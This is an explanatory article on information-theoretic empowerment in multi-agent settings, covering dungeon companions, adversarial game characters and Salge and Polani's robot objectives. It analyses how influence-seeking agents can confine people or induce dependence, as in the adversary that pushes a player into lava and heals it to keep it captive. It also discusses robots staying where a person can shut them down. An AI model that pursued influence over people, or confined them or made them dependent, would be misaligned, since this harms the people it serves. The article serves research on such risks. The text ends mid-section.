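# Maximizing one's own empowerment over other agents versus empowering them

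## What empowerment measures, and whose empowerment an agent can maximize

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change its own future. The agent can be anything that acts and perceives, such as an animal, a robot, a video game character or a person. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005, and others have since built it into robots, game characters and AI assistants. Most of the early work concerned an agent alone in its world, seeking empowerment for itself. When a second agent is present, the first can seek control over what happens to the second or help the second gain more control of its own, and these aims sometimes require opposite behaviour.

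In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a utility function that designers would not have to rewrite for each new task. They noticed that many specific goods give an organism more things it could do next. Examples are sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account. Othello players similarly try to keep their mobility high, meaning the number of legal moves they have. Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), summarizes the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

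### Actions as messages

Empowerment is defined using a loop between an agent and the world. At each time step, the agent's sensor picks up something about the world and the agent chooses an action. The action and the current state of the world together produce the next state, which the sensor again picks up in part. Klyubin and colleagues treat this loop as a communication channel in which the agent sends a message by acting and receives it, possibly garbled, through its own sensor a little later. Effects that never reach the sensor do not count. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, your empowerment is no higher for it, even if a neurosurgeon could see the neuron firing. An agent with a hundred actions that all look the same to its sensor afterwards has zero empowerment.

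In information theory, the mutual information between an action and its outcome is the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows it. Suppose four buttons each light a different lamp, and someone presses each button equally often. Without knowing which button was pressed, one needs two yes-or-no answers to identify the lit lamp. Knowing the button removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If every press instead lit a random lamp, knowing the button wouldn't help predict the lamp, and the mutual information would be 0 bits.

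Mutual information depends on the person at the buttons. Someone who only ever presses the first one sends 0 bits through perfectly good wiring. Channel capacity removes that dependence, because it is the highest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could achieve, and so it describes the wiring alone. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's action A to its later sensor reading S′:

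E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over the agent's actions and I is mutual information. The n-step form replaces the single action with a sequence and reads the sensor at the end of it:

Eₙ = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The number n is the horizon. In this form, the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance. Some later versions let it react along the way, and some count the whole path instead of the end point.

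When every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment can be calculated by counting states. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the capacity is the largest possible uncertainty about the outcome, which occurs when the agent is equally likely to end up in each state it can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, derive that empowerment in such a world equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable states within reach. On an endless grid where the agent can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, it can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, which gives 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits.

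Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on this grid. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment near it falls slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different positions, which creates more distinguishable outcomes. The gain disappears if the agent cannot see the box, which matters a good deal when the agent can push around another agent instead of a box.

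Randomness lowers empowerment. An agent with two actions that always produce their intended outcomes has 1 bit of empowerment. If each action produces the other's outcome one time in ten, the agent has 0.53 bits. Empowerment is zero when all actions lead to the same random mixture of outcomes, just as it is when they all lead to the same place.

The choice of horizon also matters. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny closed room can score as high as one in an open field, because neither calculation reaches past the adjacent cells. In a 10-by-10 maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 and about 46 reachable cells, and is highest in well-connected places. With a horizon of a hundred steps, every cell is reachable from every other, so all positions score the same and the agent can't use empowerment to choose between them. Salge and colleagues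 call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

### A score for states, and what people actually do

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximizer in the formula, the capacity-achieving distribution over actions, as "a device for scoring the state". An agent that wants high empowerment does not draw its actions from this distribution. Instead, it usually computes the empowerment of each state its available actions would lead to, then takes the action whose successor state scores highest, or scores highest on average if the outcome is uncertain.

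*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates the difference with a cliff. An agent might like to stand at the edge because being able to jump gives it one more option, but never jump because it would have fewer options at the bottom. If its footing is unreliable, the agent maximizes its empowerment by moving back from the edge. It needs no special penalty for death, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

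*Effective empowerment*, a related quantity, is the mutual information between the actions an agent takes under its actual policy and its later state, with no maximization. The name comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a paper on training assistants. It leaves out the maximization because a learning system can observe what people do but has no samples of everything they might have done. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use the n-step version, I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ), with probabilities that come from everyone's actual policies. Researchers have also used effective empowerment with large language models, to rate agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) and to train assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025).

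Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, because a person's actual behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximization, but it can be much lower. If someone can walk into any of four rooms, their empowerment is 2 bits. If they visit all four equally often, their effective empowerment is also 2 bits. If they go to the kitchen seven times out of ten and to each of the others once, it is about 1.36 bits, and if they always go to the kitchen, it is zero. All four rooms are open to them in every case. An assistant that tries to raise effective empowerment therefore responds partly to a person's habits, since a steady habit can lower the measure as much as a locked door can.

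### Four targets

Now let an agent H face a player P. Each has a sensor and a set of actions, and both act on the same world. H can choose its own actions so as to raise any of four capacities:

- **H's own empowerment**, from H's actions to what H later perceives.
- **P's empowerment**, from P's actions to what P later perceives.
- **Transfer empowerment from H to P**, from H's actions to what P later perceives.
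- **Transfer empowerment from P to H**, from P's actions to what H later perceives.

The direction of a transfer has to be stated because the literature uses both. Salge and Polani use the transfer from human to robot, which is high when the robot stays where the person can affect it. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), use the transfer from a game companion to the player, to keep the companion within reach of the player it might help. Coupled empowerment maximization means maximizing a weighted sum of this transfer, the companion's own empowerment and the player's empowerment.

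An *influence objective* rewards H for its own control over P's future states or actions, and its simplest form is the transfer from H to P. An *empowering objective* rewards H for raising P's own empowerment. The two are easy to confuse because both involve H acting on P. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) define an "altruistic" agent as one that picks the action leading to the highest empowerment for the other agent. They note that this does not maximize its ability to influence the other's state. Their "egoistic" agent picks the action leading to the highest empowerment for itself.

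### Four cells

The objectives can differ widely, as a small example shows. P will end up in one of four cells, two on each of two floors. P perceives only its own position. H sits at a set of controls and watches where P ends up.

In situation (a), P walks wherever it likes and H's controls do nothing. In (b), P sits on a cart that H drives. In (c), a lift replaces the cart, and H picks the floor before P picks the room. In (d), P walks freely again, and H has permanently opened a door to four more cells.

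| Situation | P's empowerment | Transfer from H to P | H's own empowerment | Transfer from P to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) P walks freely | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| (b) H drives the cart | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| (c) H picks the floor, P the room | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (d) P walks freely, door open | 3 bits | 0 | 0 | 3 bits |

An H with the empowering objective ranks the open door first and the cart last. An H that maximizes its transfer to P ranks the cart first and the lift second, and is indifferent between (a) and (d). This H has no reason to open the door, because doubling the places P can go adds nothing to its objective.

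If H still controls the door and P moves into each available cell with equal probability, then H's choice to open or shut the door gives it at most log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.32 bits of influence over where P ends up. So an H that wants influence would rather keep control of the door than leave it open for good, though it would give up the door for the cart.

The cart is bad for P even though P can still end up in any of the four cells. Yang and colleagues note more generally that a state can remain accessible to a person even when only other agents or outside forces move the person there. Counting the cells where P might end up would give the same result for (a) and (b). Empowerment differs because it depends on whether P's own actions determine the cell.

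H's own empowerment agrees with the influence objective here because, as with the pushable box, a co-player whom H can see and move around gives H more distinguishable outcomes. If H could not perceive P, the last two columns would be zero throughout, and an H concerned only with itself would be indifferent to who drives. The overlap therefore depends on what H perceives. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) let each character sense the positions of others nearby, but only its own rotation and health, so that the different kinds of empowerment do not overlap.

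The influence objective differs from minimizing P's empowerment. If H locks P in a single cell, P's empowerment and H's transfer to P are both zero, since nothing H does changes the outcome. An H that minimized P's empowerment would be indifferent between the locked cell and the cart, while an H that maximized influence would choose the cart.

The first three rows also show when the objectives conflict. Control over which of the four cells P ends up in is *rivalrous*, because P and H cannot both decide the same part of it. In this table, the extra cells behind the door are *non-rivalrous*, because P gains one bit of empowerment and H loses none. Salge and colleagues report both situations where one agent's empowerment rises only if another's falls and situations where selfish maximization leaves every agent with plenty of empowerment.

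### Why a freely moving player is noise

In (a), H has no influence because its controls don't work, but working controls would not necessarily give it any. For example, suppose the four cells form a ring and H and P can each push the cart zero to three places, so that P's final cell depends on the sum of the two pushes.

If P never pushes, H alone determines the final cell and has 2 bits. If P pushes by each of the four amounts equally often, and H cannot tell which is coming, the final cell is equally likely to be any of the four whatever H does, so H has 0 bits even though its controls work perfectly. If P pushes by zero or one with equal chance, H has 1 bit. Mutual information measures H's influence as the uncertainty about P's cell minus the uncertainty that remains once H's action is known. That remaining uncertainty comes entirely from P's movement, which acts as noise in H's channel.

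Shah and colleagues' method for continuous motion treats each agent's own actions as the signal and everyone else's as interference. In one dimension, their formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise). With a signal of strength 3 and sensor noise of 1, an agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If another agent's movements add 2 to the noise, the first agent's empowerment falls to half a bit, although its own abilities have not changed.

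An H that wants more influence over P can therefore acquire stronger controls, get P to move less, or learn to predict P. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv's *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012) distinguishes what an agent can transmit when it knows the other's action from what it can transmit when it does not, and in the ring this difference is as large as possible. If H knows P's push in advance, it can add whatever is needed to reach the cell it chooses. H's empowerment then returns to 2 bits and P's falls to zero, although P can push as freely as before. Prediction can also be harmless. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down when it comes too close to a person, and a better forecast of the person's movements helped it identify which positions were safe for its own empowerment. The robot did not have to hold the person still to gain this benefit.

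H can also be a source of noise for P. If H pushes at random, P loses control of its own position, so an H with the empowering objective has reason to keep still or become predictable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include this effect in the definition by treating a robot's policy as part of the channel through which a human's actions affect the future.

### What more options for P can hide

If H drives the cart in (b) to whichever cell P points at, P's actions again determine P's position, so P's empowerment is 2 bits, the same as when P walked. H's transfer to P is also 2 bits, since H could drive anywhere. These figures are compatible because each calculation varies one party's choices while holding the other's habits fixed. However, P would keep the 2 bits after H left only if P could walk. Empowerment calculated over a horizon that ends before H leaves doesn't distinguish walking from relying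 on H to drive.

Increasing P's empowerment need not help P, either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who has one of four possible goals and three time steps to reach it. A robot can enable one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. The second lets the person reach any of the four goals. It allows 13 histories, one for each goal at each of the three steps and one in which nothing happens, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore enables the switches, and the person can't reach the goal that the second interface would have let them reach.

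So the empowering objective does not guarantee help, and the influence objective does not guarantee harm. The cart and the locked room are cases of *confinement*, in which P can reach fewer states by its own actions. The obliging driver is a case of *induced dependence*, in which P keeps its options only as long as H keeps acting. For a game character, a robot or a human carer, we need to determine when each objective favours helping the other party and when it favours confinement or dependence.

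## Game characters built to help or hinder a player

Most video games contain non-player characters, which software controls. Some help the player and others hinder them. Designers usually script these characters for the situations they expect, and the scripts fail when a game generates its own levels or the player does something unexpected. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that would behave sensibly without a script or a description of the player's goal, so they had it maximize a weighted sum of empowerments. Two years later, a version that subtracted the player's empowerment produced an adversary.

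The idea began in research on software that makes art and music with people. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2016), in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, proposed that an agent should maximize its own empowerment while either maximizing or minimizing its partner's. They thought some restrictions could help a partner. A drawing program that leaves a painter only thick brushes for a while may help the painter master them, but one that never gives the other brushes back is sabotaging the work. Because an agent may find it hard to judge when to lift a restriction, they suggested simply minimizing the partner's empowerment as a shortcut to useful, temporary restrictions, although minimization alone gives the agent no reason to stop.

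### Three terms and their weights

The companion lives in a small dungeon game. The player walks through rooms and corridors, fights enemies and tries to reach a goal. The player acts first in each round, then the companion, then the enemies. A character can take a step, shoot in the direction it faces or do nothing. For each action a that is open to it, the companion works out a score and then takes the action with the highest one:

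score(a) = αP · 𝔼[EP] + αC · 𝔼[EC] + αT · 𝔼[ET]

EP is the player's empowerment, EC is the companion's own, and ET is the transfer empowerment from the companion to the player. The αs are weights. 𝔼 denotes an average over the ways the round might go, needed because the companion cannot know what the player will do. The companion evaluates the player's empowerment at the player's next turn, after the enemies have moved, and the other two after the player has taken that turn.

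Guckelsberger and colleagues set the weights to 0.5 for the player, 0.2 for the companion and 0.3 for the transfer, with a horizon of two steps. They found these values by experiment and kept them in every scene.

The player's term favours actions that leave the player with more distinguishable futures. The companion's term keeps it alive and mobile so it can keep helping. The transfer term keeps the companion where it can affect what the player perceives. This usually means staying nearby, but a companion that could unlock doors from a distant terminal might do best to stay there.

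The transfer term rewards the companion for its own control over what the player perceives, and it makes up nearly a third of the weight in the companion's formula. The designers included it because a companion that cannot affect the player cannot help either, but the formula counts this influence whether or not the companion uses it to help.

### Rescue, and why wounds have to matter

In the first scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion has the enemy in its sights. A dead player has zero empowerment, so the player's term is highest if the companion shoots the enemy or steps into the path of the bullet. The companion kills the enemy whenever the player's term has a weight above zero, regardless of the weights on the other two terms, and even if the enemy poses no danger to the companion.

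At first the companion protected the player only when the player was close to death. In many games a character with one health point left runs and shoots as well as a healthy one, and loses these abilities only at zero. Suppose the player has three health points, each shot removes one, and the companion looks two steps ahead. The player can't die within two steps, so a hit does not change the player's empowerment and the companion has no reason to prevent it.

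Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by tying health to the ability to act. A character with h of its m health points carries out its chosen action with probability γ = h/m, and otherwise does nothing. For a character in an open room that can step to four neighbouring cells or stay put, one-step empowerment is then 2.32 bits at full health, 1.53 at three quarters, 1 at half and 0.5 at a quarter. Each wound now lowers the player's empowerment within a short horizon, so the companion also protects the player from injuries that would not be fatal. A companion that could look far enough ahead would not need the rule, because it would foresee the death that the injuries lead to. But looking further ahead takes much more computation, since the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

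### Staying close without getting in the way

The second scene has two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. When the player goes through it, a companion maximizing only its own empowerment would stay behind. The companion can reach 13 cells in two steps from the middle of an open room but only 5 from inside the corridor. Counting only positions, entering therefore reduces its empowerment by about 1.38 bits, or 0.28 after applying the 0.2 weight on its own empowerment. With a transfer weight of 0.3, it would have to gain about 0.92 bits of influence over the player to offset this loss. In the simulation, the companion followed the player through when the transfer weight was at least 0.3 and the other settings were at their defaults.

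The third scene was meant to test another problem, which is following too closely. If a companion stands still directly east of the player in an open room, the player can reach 11 cells in two steps instead of 13, because the companion occupies one cell and blocks the only two-step route to the cell behind it. A companion standing diagonally next to the player blocks only one cell. The player also obstructs the companion, so without the transfer term the two characters would tend to drift apart. With all three terms, the companion settles at the player's corners without an explicit rule to do so, close enough to be useful but off the lines the player moves along.

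The third scene also exposed a flaw in the companion's model of the player. The companion treated all of the player's available actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. It therefore tended to stay out of the player's line of fire, sometimes by running away from the player it was supposed to help.

The fix was to make the companion trust the player. When it forecasts the player's next move, it now leaves out any action whose probability of reducing the companion's own empowerment from above zero to zero exceeds a set threshold. It still considers player actions that carry a small risk of killing it, since these might help the player a great deal. It compares its empowerment just before and after the player's move, so that it does not attribute the effects of enemies' actions to the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind, unlike the health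 rule, strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. They would extend it so that the companion expects an ally to favour actions in proportion to how much they raise its partner's empowerment.

Trust changes the companion's prediction of what the player will do, not its objective. With the same three weights, the companion may stay or flee depending on that prediction. The prediction can be wrong, so a trusting companion would stay in the line of fire of a player who enjoys shooting companions.

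### When the companion dies for the player

In the last scene, separate enemies threaten the companion and the player at once. If the player has health to spare, the companion first gets out of danger and lets the player take a hit. It then kills the player's attacker and finally deals with its own. If the player has only one health point left, the companion saves the player and dies.

A simplified calculation shows how fixed weights can produce both choices. It assumes that each kind of empowerment counts as 1 at full strength, that a wound halves the player's, and that a dead character controls and perceives nothing. If the hit would only wound the player, a companion that saves itself scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.75, while one that dies to prevent the wound scores 0.5. If the hit would kill the player, saving itself scores only 0.2, because the companion has no one left to influence, while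 dying for the player still scores 0.5. If its own empowerment had more weight than the player's, this simplified companion would let the player die.

In all these scenes, the companion's influence over the player and the player's own empowerment were largely compatible. Killing an enemy preserves both, as does following the player into the next room. The companion could not gain influence by taking away the player's options, since it could not push the player, close a door or use up a supply they both needed. Guckelsberger and colleagues listed traps, door openers and shared health packs among the things to try next. Until someone tries them, it is hard to know how a companion with a weight of 0.3 on influence would behave when it could gain influence by reducing the player's freedom.

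### Reversing the sign

For their 2018 adversary, Guckelsberger and colleagues kept the three terms but gave the player's term a negative weight. They lengthened the horizon to three steps and added lava, tiles that restore health, and turrets that fire when someone steps on a distant trigger. The experimenters controlled the player. By default, characters could only move or do nothing, and the experimenters added other abilities scenario by scenario.

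| Character | Weight on its own empowerment | Weight on the player's | Weight on transfer to the player | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Adversary, default | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Adversary, "daredevil" | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 3 |

The first experiment used an arena with a wall across the middle and a small gap at each end. The default adversary could shoot, but it stayed in its own half because the gaps restricted its movement and a weight of 0.1 on transfer was too small to draw it through them. When the player entered its half, it killed the player with two shots. The "daredevil" calculated that it had much less to lose, so it went through the gap and hunted the player down. When the player could shoot back, the adversary needed no further learning or new rule to dodge and keep its distance, because the futures it considered now included its own death.

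A turret experiment separated the terms more clearly. The adversary stood next to several triggers on one side of a wall, while the player walked past the turrets on the other side. The adversary could not perceive the damage, so its own empowerment could not guide its choice of trigger, but the other two terms could. A hit changes the player's health, which the player perceives, so the transfer was highest at the trigger whose turret could hit the player. The wound also lowered the player's empowerment through the health rule. The adversary chose the correct triggers and waited between them while the player moved from one turret to the next. When the player neared the goal and came within reach, the adversary left the triggers and attacked directly. When the adversary had only one health point, it stayed back and shot from a distance.

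These adversaries used the same crude model of the player as the early companion, in which every action was equally likely. One adversary that could fly over lava retreated there from the player's close-range attacks, even though its model predicted that the player was as likely to follow it into the lava as to stay on the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest modelling the player as an empowerment maximizer instead. They advise against assuming that the player wants to minimize the adversary's empowerment, because a human player may only want to get past it.

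### Keeping the player alive in the lava

The most instructive scenario takes place on a platform surrounded by lava. Both characters have four health points and lose one for each turn they spend in the lava. The adversary can only move at first. It walks up to the player and blocks the way, much as an Othello player might limit an opponent's moves.

When the adversary can also push, it shoves the player off the platform and then blocks every route back until the player dies. If it can heal the player as well, it still pushes the player into the lava, but it starts healing once the player is nearly dead. Each healing action restores one health point, which is what a turn in the lava removes, so the player stays alive but never has enough health to survive the walk back. When Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, the adversary let the player die.

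The adversary pushes the player into the lava and confines it there by blocking its return because the player's empowerment has a negative weight. A player in the lava loses health each turn, so its actions fail more often, and fewer sequences of actions end with it alive. Back on the platform, it could reach more places and would stop losing health. Blocking the return also keeps the adversary close to the player, which the transfer term rewards, but the negative weight is the reason to leave the player in the lava.

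Something other than minimizing the player's empowerment must lead the adversary to heal the player. A dead player has no empowerment, while even a very weak living player usually has some, so an adversary that only minimized the player's empowerment would let the player die.

Most of the reward comes from the adversary's own empowerment. The adversary can see the player's relative position and push the player, so a living player gives it additional distinguishable outcomes, just as a pushable box did for the lone agent on a grid. The health rule probably strengthens this effect. A player with one of four health points fails to carry out three quarters of its actions, so it moves less and adds less noise to the adversary's control over where it ends up. A weak player is therefore more useful for the adversary's control than a strong or dead one.

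The transfer term also favors keeping the player alive, because the adversary can affect a living player's position and health, both of which the player perceives. But its weight is only 0.1, and the healing stopped when the experimenters lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, so the transfer term alone was not enough to sustain the healing.

Leaving aside effects on later turns, the adversary heals when

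αA · (gain in its own empowerment) + αT · (its transfer to the player) > |αP| · (the player's remaining empowerment),

where αA is the weight on its own empowerment and each quantity is compared with what it would be if the player were dead. For example, say that having a living player to push around adds 0.6 bits to the adversary's empowerment, that its transfer to the player is 0.5 bits and that the player has 0.4 bits left. With the default weights, the left side is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the right side is 0.20, so the adversary heals. If αA falls to 0.1, the left side is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, and the adversary lets the player die. The bits here are invented, but the reversal is the one that the experimenters saw.

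The healing adds induced dependence to the confinement. The player can act only while the adversary keeps healing it, and will die within a turn or two if the adversary stops. The adversary also created the need for healing. An ordinary helper could make a player dependent without doing either of these things on purpose, for example by carrying it across lava that it could not cross alone. In the experiment, dependence is useful to the adversary because the player cannot end it.

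A single act of healing would look like help. Without it, the player would die and their empowerment would fall to zero, so healing raises it. A companion with the 2016 weights and a healing action would have good reason to do the same. The difference between the two characters appears over the following turns, when the companion would gain from letting the player back onto the platform and the adversary gains from preventing it. To tell them apart, an observer has to compare the player's situation with what it would have been without the other character, or check whether the player can walk away.

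The example also complicates the idea that hostility is what makes an agent dangerous to a co-player. A more hostile adversary, meaning one with a larger negative weight on the player's empowerment, would have killed the player sooner. The adversary held the player captive only because it had a self-interested reason to keep the player alive, which was to have somebody to act on.

### What happened over 39,240 games

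In his doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), Guckelsberger describes the companion and adversary experiments as "qualitative, observational vignette studies". The researchers designed scenes, watched what happened and published videos. For the adversary, they concentrated on the combinations of abilities and surroundings that changed its behaviour most. This is a reasonable way to find out what behaviour a formula can produce, and the healing adversary would be interesting even if it had appeared only once. But the method gives little idea of how often a companion would help in a game not designed around it.

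*A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland with Guckelsberger as adviser, tested this on a much larger scale, in 39,240 games with varying rules on 120 maps. A program took the player's role using Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations and favouring those that turn out well. Its partner was one of three characters that maximized coupled empowerment with different weights. A character that acted at random served as the comparison.

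As intended, the player scored fewer points alongside the character with adversarial weights than alongside the random one. No supportive behaviour emerged, but the weights still changed how often the player and the other character chose each action.

One possible reason is that removing options affects a goal more reliably than adding them. An adversary that removes all of the player's options also removes any that would have scored points, but a companion that doubles the player's options may not add any that score, as with the board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect the method to work in games where progress brings more options and influence. They think most games are like that, and games in which players collect weapons or build armies certainly are. It is less clear that progress brings more options and influence within two or three moves, which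 is as far ahead as their characters looked.

The short horizon would hurt a companion more than an adversary. An adversary can hinder a player effectively by standing in a doorway, which takes almost no foresight, while helping may mean clearing a path the player will need ten moves later. A companion that treats all of the player's actions as equally likely is also preparing for a player who moves aimlessly, which a tree-search program does not do. It might keep five routes open when the player needs only one and would benefit more from having an enemy removed.

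The player may have contributed to the result too. A helper can do little to raise the score of a program that already plays well, but an opponent can still lower it. Cooperation also depends on how the player predicts its partner's moves. If the program's simulations treat those moves as random, it cannot plan a route that relies on the partner to deal with an enemy, even if the partner would do so. The early companion had to trust the player before it would stay close, and a player may need similar trust in a companion before the companion's help is of much use.

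Winning may be a problem for this kind of companion. In a game that ends when the player reaches the goal, no action has any effect afterwards, so the player's empowerment is zero, as it is after death. The companion would then have an incentive to keep the player near the goal, where winning adds to the player's options, but no incentive to help the player take the last step. The cliff edge in the discussion of single agents poses the same problem, except that here the player wants to take that step. Designers could avoid the problem by assigning a separate value to a won game, but that would mean telling the companion something about the player's goal after all.

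Guckelsberger and colleagues warned that the weights they chose for the companion might not suit every game. They suggested either ranking the weighted terms so that the player's empowerment always came first, or using an automated search to adjust the weights over many games.

Comparing the player's score and empowerment in the same games would help decide between these explanations. If a companion raised the player's empowerment but not the player's score, predicting the player's options better would not be enough, and the designers would need to reconsider whether those options were worth having. If the companion did not raise the player's empowerment either, the problem would more likely be the horizon, the weights or the prediction of what the player would do next.

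## A robot that stays within a person's control

The dungeon companion's formula counted the companion's influence over the player. Salge and Polani reversed this term in their proposal for robots, so that a robot scores higher when a person can influence it. They combined the reversed term with the robot's own empowerment and the person's, and offered the three quantities in place of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

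Asimov's laws, from a 1942 short story, require a robot to keep people from harm, to obey them unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless that would break either of the other rules. Several of his stories are about loopholes in these laws. Salge and Polani attribute much of the difficulty to the laws being written in ordinary language. Courts still argue about what counts as harm, and a robot, with a different body and different sensors, has even less basis for deciding. Salge and Polani wanted quantities that a robot could calculate from a model of the effects of its own actions and a person's.

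The person's empowerment replaces the First Law, because injury and obstruction both reduce what someone can do. Transfer empowerment from human to robot corresponds loosely to obedience, and the robot's own empowerment to self-protection. Salge and Polani meant this to guide a robot when its main job leaves several actions open, or when an emergency stop would do damage because someone depends on what the robot is doing. They do not present it as a complete ethics for robots.

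The simulations are proofs of principle. A robot and a person share a flat area with obstacles, and a program calculates one of the three quantities for each position the robot could occupy. The resulting maps show where a robot maximizing that quantity would head, but they don't show it moving.

### Keeping away from people

In the first simulation, mentioned earlier, a robot shuts down whenever it comes within a set distance of a person. Its empowerment is zero inside that circle and lower than usual just outside it, since the person might step closer. A robot maximizing its own empowerment therefore keeps its distance, though it can safely stay closer when it is behind someone it expects to walk away.

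People also reduce a robot's empowerment by being hard to predict. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two disc-shaped agents that bounce off each other without damage. The first looked four steps ahead and always took the turn leading to the highest empowerment. The second either came straight on or turned at random. Most of the first agent's plotted paths ended in a collision when the second came straight on, but only three did when it turned at random. A collision with a known outcome adds no noise, so it reduces the first agent's empowerment very little. If the two discs already overlapped, the rebound even gave the first one extra speed, which let it reach more places.

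This robot avoids unpredictability, and it avoids harm only where harm reduces its own abilities. It would keep less distance from someone walking in a straight line than from someone wandering about. Salge and colleagues note that the robot would avoid all collisions if collisions could break its motors, and that a designer could deliberately include such a breakdown in its model.

This objective alone gives the robot no reason to stay near people unless they repair or recharge it, so Salge and Polani expect it to drift away from them over time. They describe an earlier physical robot that followed a person around a room and used an empowerment map to avoid tight passages, but its programmers had hand-coded it to follow the person.

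### Blocking the laser

The second simulation scores the robot's positions by the person's empowerment. A laser beam bars the person's way, but the robot can block it with its body without being hurt. When the person is near the beam, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in front of the laser, because they can then walk past. It is lowest if the robot stands right beside them, because it takes up space they could have moved into. The robot's position makes no difference when it is far from both the person and the laser.

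Blocking the beam increases a person's empowerment only if they are near it. On an open grid like the one used earlier, a person can reach 25 cells in three steps. If an impassable beam runs directly alongside them, they can reach only 16, so a robot that blocks the whole beam raises their empowerment from 4 bits to 4.64. If the person stands one cell farther back, blocking the beam adds 0.25 bits, and if they stand two cells farther back, it adds 0.06. At three cells farther back it adds nothing, because they could not cross in three steps anyway.

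In a 2017 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge says that a person standing next to the beam is in effect announcing that they want to cross. But the formula doesn't include what the person wants, so the robot gives the same help to someone who has stopped beside the beam to tie a shoelace as to someone in a hurry to get through. That is harmless when the robot has nothing else to do, but it could matter if someone elsewhere needed its help.

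Maximizing a person's empowerment guards against a robot obeying the First Law by confining people. Salge recalls robots in Asimov's fiction that put all humans in "safe containers". A person in a container may never be injured but can do very little, so a robot that maximizes their empowerment has a reason to let them out.

This protection depends on the horizon. Salge and Polani expect their robot to stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but not to account for the benefit of a restriction that reduces people's options now and preserves more of them later, such as an environmental policy. A longer horizon would let the robot consider such benefits. It would also give the robot a reason to restrict someone today to preserve their options next year, and if its forecast were wrong, the restriction could bring no benefit.

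### Who should influence whom

Neither of these two quantities keeps the robot at the person's service. In the laser simulation, the robot has no reason to be anywhere in particular until the person comes within a few steps of the beam. Transfer empowerment from human to robot is meant to give it one. Salge and Polani calculate this as how much the person's movements can affect the robot's later position, again including the mechanism that turns the robot off at close range.

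The map shows a ring of slightly higher values around the person, at the shutdown distance. Suppose the robot is just outside that distance, and the person can either step forward, which stops it, or stay put, which lets it keep running. The robot's later position can then carry up to one bit of information about the person's choice. If the robot is far away, neither choice stops it, and if it is well inside that distance, it stays off either way. The maximizing robot therefore waits near the shutdown distance, where the person can decide whether it runs.

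In a further simulation, the robot copies the direction of the person's movement whenever it has a clear view of them. Transfer is then high wherever the robot can see the person without being close enough to shut down. Salge and Polani call this "operational proximity" because it depends on whether the person can affect the robot, not on the physical distance between them. The experimenters programmed the copying in advance, so the map shows where a copying robot should stand, but not that a robot would start copying to raise its score.

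The dungeon companion also followed the player, although its transfer term ran the other way, from companion to player. Either direction can therefore keep a robot close to a person, but Salge and Polani give two reasons for preferring the one from human to robot.

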